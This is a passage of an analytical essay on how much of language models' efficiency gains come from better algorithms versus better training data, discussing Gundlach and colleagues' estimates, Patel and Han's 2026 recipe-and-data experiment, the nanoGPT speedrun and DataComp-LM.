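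These results suggest that algorithmic progress was very different from a steady stream of small inventions, but they depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷, as Epoch AI points out. The conclusions concern training runs of about 10²³ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude more than any of the experiments used. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute to see whether its curve continues.

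Gundlach and colleagues first put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930x, then lowered it to 3,360x in a later revision. In the revision, varying the measured difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Over the eleven years from 2012, that is 1.8x to 2.6x a year, a narrower range than most of the statistical estimates give. But this range allows for an error in only one number, and the paper acknowledges that the LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning.

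The paper also compares its total with the 22,000x from the 2024 study and finds that 6,930x falls short by a factor of about 3. This understates the gap, because the 22,000x covers only the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Over nine years, the paper's own rate of 2.23x a year gives about 1,400x, which is short by a factor of around 16. Better data could explain part of the gap, as could any of the biases already described.

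When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old model is the baseline. Take a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows exponentially, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2x, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate it, so progress against that baseline is zero. Both results are correct, but a forecaster can't use a comparison with 2012 to estimate how much compute next year's methods will save relative to today's.

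### What the spread does to a forecast

Forecasters who use effective compute calculate its growth by multiplying the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 3,375x in three years. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10x instead, effective compute grows 50x a year, or 125,000x in three years.

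| Saving from software per year | Growth in effective compute per year | After three years | Time to grow 125,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 1,000x | 5.1 years |
| 3x | 15x | 3,375x | 4.3 years |
| 10x | 50x | 125,000x | 3.0 years |
| 50x | 250x | 15.6 million | 2.1 years |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Ho's 80% interval, and after three years they differ by a factor of more than 15,000. The spread in the last column is smaller. If a capability requires 125,000 times today's effective compute, it would be expected in three years at 10x and in a little over four at 3x. Those two rates give a 37-fold difference in effective compute after three years, but shift the expected date by only 16 months.

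For some forecasts, even that overstates the problem. The values of k from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 imply software savings of 3.1x and 20x a year, but both estimates are based on the same trend of 0.55 capability units a year. If compute keeps growing 5x a year, both predict another 0.55 units next year. Their predictions differ only if compute growth changes. If it slowed to 2x a year, capability would rise by 0.37 units a year with the Llama 2 value and by 0.44 with the Llama 3.1 value. Mixing the two estimates causes errors, for instance when a forecast takes the fast rate of software progress from one study and the strong effect of compute from another.

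Scale dependence would make a slowdown worse than this. The calculation assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace when compute growth slows, but measured software progress would slow too if past gains came mainly from designs whose advantage grows with compute. With the exponents of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by only 1.3x a year if compute grew 2x a year, compared with 1.9x if compute grew 5x. Multiplying the lower compute growth rate by an unchanged software growth rate would then make the forecast too high.

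The spread matters most when estimating how soon a smaller developer could match today's best models. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP now, in three years it will take 3.7 × 10²⁴ if the compute needed falls 3x a year, or 10²³ if it falls 10x a year, which many more organisations could afford. Both rates may be too high, though. Developers gained a great deal by replacing LSTMs with transformers, but they can do that only once. The transformer's advantage also grows in larger runs, but that growth doesn't further reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability.

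## Separating better data from better algorithms

Developers usually change a model's data and its algorithms at the same time, so most estimates of software progress can't separate the two. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He suggested modelling AI progress with three terms (compute, algorithms and data) instead of crediting algorithms with everything that compute doesn't explain.

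Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to its larger and better-chosen dataset. However, the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2-7B on about 2 trillion, so Qwen3-8B took roughly 20 times as much compute. Millidge thinks a model trained on text like Llama 2's would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, but nobody has tested this.

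He also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which are unusually capable for their size. *DataComp-LM* lists a 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model at 69.9% on the MMLU exam and the Llama 2 model of the same size at 45.8%. The comparison has no token count for Phi-3, so here too some of the difference could come from longer training. Millidge's remaining evidence is the money that laboratories pay data suppliers.

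In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this the best argument he knows for the view that data drives most software progress. He also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Software progress of 10x a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of the data explanation, but he isn't sure the explanation works quantitatively.

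Millidge mostly uses "better data" to mean data that resembles the tasks people test models on. Llama 2 may well contain more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, or about what spam looked like in different years, but no benchmark measures that.

Millidge is fairly confident from his own experience but acknowledges he offers no detailed evidence. He also names algorithmic advances, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and thinks algorithms may have started to contribute more. To settle the question, he proposes training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute budget each time. He expects the data to make most of the difference.

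### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and his co-author Han published a version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and schedule for the size of the training steps) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model.

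They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and processed at most 2,048 tokens at once. Patel and Han searched for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each budget, so that a badly chosen model size wouldn't hurt any combination's results.

They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss on held-out training text wouldn't have been comparable, because each collection has its own held-out text. To express a difference in scores as compute, they took the older version's score at a given compute budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer version reached it. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute-equivalent gain.

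| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x–1.57x |
| Newer recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x–1.29x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |

The gain from data is 3.24 times the gain from recipes, which supports Millidge's prediction.

### Why the two gains overlap

The joint gain of 1.57x a year comes to about 15x over six years, less than the 44x or so that the two separate gains would multiply to if they were independent savings in compute. The error bars don't explain the difference, since the low ends of the separate gains multiply to 26x and the high end of the joint gain is 20x. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among algorithms.

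Because of the overlap, the credit each side gets depends on which change comes first. Assuming that both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data, the two possible orders are:

| Order | Gain from data | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then recipe | 12x | 1.25x |
| Recipe first, then data | 4x | 3.7x |

Data gives the larger gain in both orders, but in the second the two gains are nearly equal. One solution is to average over the orders, which economists call taking the Shapley value. Epoch AI used this method for image recognition on ImageNet and attributed about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data, although data there meant more pictures, not better ones. Averaging Patel and Han's gains the same way, on a log scale, gives about 7x for data and 2.2x for recipes, so data accounts for 72% of the joint gain.

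Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple model:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

This accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores. The overlap concerns compute, not test scores, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 88% figure.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose newer data adds 5.4 points to a model's score, a newer recipe adds 2.84, and the two together add exactly their sum, 8.24. Converting points to compute depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. If it adds 5, the separate gains are equivalent to 10^(5.4/5), or 12x, and 10^(2.84/5), or 3.7x, as much compute. But if a model with both improvements gains 7 points from each tenfold increase, its extra 8.24 points are equivalent to 10^(8.24/7),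 or 15x, which is well below the 44x that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The 88% is also consistent with a real interaction, because it averages over all 49 combinations, whereas the joint gain depends only on the oldest pair and the newest. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much of the other 12% is interaction and how much is noise.

A forecaster who uses these results should take the joint rate of 1.57x a year. Multiplying the separate rates gives 1.87x a year, which overstates the gain over six years by a factor of about three.

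### What the experiment leaves out

Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four million times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment. Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may learn almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times.

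But the small scale could also understate the value of data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of newer collections being better selected, but not of their being larger. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and a model would have to go through OpenWebText more than 1,700 times to train on that many.

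Patel and Han think algorithmic work since 2019 was valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Such improvements save little or no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old methods still work.

The starting date excludes even more. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers. It also leaves out the switch from Kaplan's balance of parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's, because Patel and Han balanced the two for every recipe, including the old ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of their total to those two changes and a factor of only 2.6 to all the smaller ones combined, which is not far from Patel and Han's 3.7x for recipes. The two studies therefore differ much less on algorithms than their conclusions suggest, because most of the gain that Gundlach and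 colleagues count comes from changes that Patel and Han's experiment leaves out.

Patel and Han mention several other weaknesses. They had to extrapolate the gains for the NeoX recipe and the Pile collection. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the patents, legal opinions and program code it contains are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. A coding benchmark might have ranked the collections quite differently. NeoX scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget but had a lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han mainly tuned the peak size of the training steps for each recipe, so they consider the gains from recipes more uncertain than the error bars imply.

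Most of the collections are also selections from Common Crawl. The experiment doesn't cover synthetic text, expert examples or reinforcement-learning tasks, which are central to Millidge's argument. The 12x gain comes from choosing better among existing web pages, and developers can't repeat that indefinitely.

### The gap that algorithms leave

The opposite approach is to add up the known algorithmic improvements and see how much of the overall gain is left to attribute to data. Gundlach and colleagues' original total was a factor of 3.2 below the 2024 study's 22,000x, and their revised total is a factor of 6.5 below it. They say the gap could come from data selection, better tokenizers, an error in their extrapolation or many small innovations that they didn't test.

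One reader in an online discussion observed that the original gap, taken at face value, limits data to a factor of about 3 over eleven years. That would be 1.1x a year, far below Patel and Han's 1.51x.

The gap is a poor upper limit, however. Correcting for the mismatch in years described earlier raises the revised gap to nearly 30x over nine years, or 1.45x a year. This is close to Patel and Han's figure for data, but the agreement means little because the gap also reflects every other omission and error.

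A more basic problem is that the 22,000x estimate is based on loss, as is the progress measured by Gundlach and colleagues, who trained all their models on one dataset, C4. If better data raises benchmark scores without reducing loss on the standard test texts, the 22,000x doesn't include that gain, so subtracting the contribution of algorithms can't reveal it.

Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, confirmed in the same discussion that it measures progress by loss, not by performance on tasks. He wrote that the paper doesn't claim that data accounts for the gap, and doesn't try to explain broader improvements in capability. He also rejected the view that better data accounts for all the improvement. He thinks many specific changes had many specific effects that are "hard to count" in the same units. The two main results, that some gains depend on scale and that the rate of progress depends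 on the baseline, would hold even if the total were wrong by a factor of ten.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gundlach and colleagues give a figure for data, a gain of at most 3x. They took it from other research, consider it highly uncertain and leave it out of their total.

### Why loss can miss better data

Most tokens in a test text are ordinary words, and every token counts equally towards the loss. A benchmark score might instead depend on a few thousand answers. If a developer replaces forum chatter in the training data with worked mathematics problems, the model may answer many more exam questions but be no better at predicting an encyclopaedia article.

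*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that changing the text used to measure loss, or the task, can change which dataset looks better. It compares models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large web-based dataset. When loss was measured on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations. When loss was measured on program code, the curves separated, and the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag even where their loss was worse. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models improved sooner.

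Algorithms seem to have this problem to a lesser degree. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how the loss on one text predicts the loss on other texts and tasks. Changing the training data shifted this relationship the most. Changing the model's size, optimiser settings or tokenizer had little or no effect, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design.

Loss is therefore a reasonable measure for comparing algorithms, since two designs trained on the same data that reach the same loss probably do about equally well on tasks. When the training data differs, models with the same loss may perform very differently on tasks. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are thus more trustworthy for algorithms than for the remaining share left to data.

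Benchmarks can detect better data, but they can also give higher scores to models trained on data chosen to resemble the test. Patel and Han's 12x figure partly reflects how much more closely UltraFineWeb matches OLMES than OpenWebText does.

### Faster training on the same text

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun shows what algorithms can achieve when the data doesn't change. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on text from FineWeb. They use eight H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible.

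According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun started from a program that Andrej Karpathy published in early 2024, which needed the equivalent of 45 minutes of training. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds, set in May 2026. The developers who set it added an adjustable gate to the attention mechanism, which let them train for 30 fewer steps and saved 0.6 seconds.

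The record time fell from 45 minutes to 81.2 seconds, a factor of 33, or 5.8x a year over the two years of the contest. This rate is misleading because Karpathy's program reproduced a model from 2019, and contestants made much of the early progress by adding methods that other researchers had already published, such as newer ways of encoding a token's position. Over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is 1.65x a year. After January 2025, once the contestants had caught up, the pace was about 1.8x a year.

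Contestants can set a faster record by using the chips more efficiently as well as by using less compute. By one estimate of the FLOP behind each record, more efficient chip use accounts for a factor of only about 1.1. Algorithms would then account for roughly 30x, about eight times the 3.7x that Patel and Han found for recipes at a similar scale.

Part of the difference comes from the goal. Speedrun contestants tune everything for one model size, one dataset, one loss and one machine, and some of their tricks probably wouldn't work in a larger model. OLMo-2's developers needed a recipe for much larger models and didn't try to minimise the time to a particular loss. Patel and Han's conclusion therefore depends on which recipe represents 2025. With a recipe tuned as aggressively as the speedrun record, algorithms might have shown a larger gain than data, at least when measured by loss.

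### Better text with the same recipe

*DataComp-LM* compares datasets by letting participants choose the training text while the organisers fix the model, the number of tokens and the training settings. It has five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks and is adjusted so that random guessing scores 0.

These are results for models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens with about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP:

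| Training text | CORE score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Web text, best 10% by a classifier | 41.0 |

Other results in the same paper allow a rough conversion to compute. Doubling the training tokens raised the score by 3.2 points for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu and by 4.8 points for one trained on the finished DCLM dataset. At those rates, the 6.8-point gap between C4 and the filtered text is equivalent to a 2.7x to 4.4x increase in compute. This roughly agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, who say that most of the older web datasets in the comparison are within a factor of 3 of one another.

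That is much less than Patel and Han's 12x, and it comes from training runs with over 500 times as much compute. The gap would make sense if data quality mattered less at larger scales, as Patel and Han suspect. But the two studies also use different datasets and benchmarks, so the comparison can't confirm this.

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both came out in 2024, but a model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM scored 44.1, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using twice the compute, scored 41.9. The choice of which dataset represents each year can therefore change the measured trend considerably, as can the choice of recipe.

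The largest reduction in compute that *DataComp-LM* reports comes from a less well controlled comparison. Its final model scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, compared with 66.2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. Meta used its own training recipe, and its model scored slightly higher, so the 6.6x difference in compute isn't purely due to better data.

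Small experiments seem able to identify the better dataset. Across ten ways of choosing the text, the scores of 412-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for 2.8-billion-parameter models. The ranking of datasets also changed little under different training settings, which supports Patel and Han's finding that the effects on scores are mostly additive. However, Patel and Han's largest budget was only half of the smallest one here, and the size of the gain may change even if the ranking is stable.

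Improvements in data can also overlap. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and other selected sources to C4 raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding the same sources to DCLM lowered it by 1.2. DCLM's better filtering had apparently already provided most of the benefit.

The classifier behind the 41.0 was trained to favor text that resembles answers to instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. When the researchers used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the score was 35.7. Copied test questions don't explain the result, because the model's scores rose slightly when the researchers removed passages that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag and trained it again. Text written as clear answers could still help more on benchmarks than in other kinds of work, and the researchers note that their models were weaker at code and mathematics.

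### Dividing up a 600-fold fall in cost

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, tries to divide up a single improvement. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open language model, matches GPT-2 on the CORE score. He puts the cost of training it at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a fall of about 600x. The post suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
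|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| More efficient use of the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

These factors were chosen to multiply to 600, and the post describes them as a plausible guess that hadn't been checked in detail. Over seven years, the 5x for learning algorithms is about 1.26x a year, nearly the same as Patel and Han's 1.24x. The 8x for data is about 1.35x a year, somewhat below their 1.51x.

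GPT-2's developers trained on pages linked from Reddit, and Karpathy trained nanochat on FineWeb-Edu. Anyone can download nanochat, so a researcher could train it on OpenWebText instead and see how much more compute it needs to reach the same score. A full run costs $73, so this would be a cheap way to replace the guess of 8x with a measurement.
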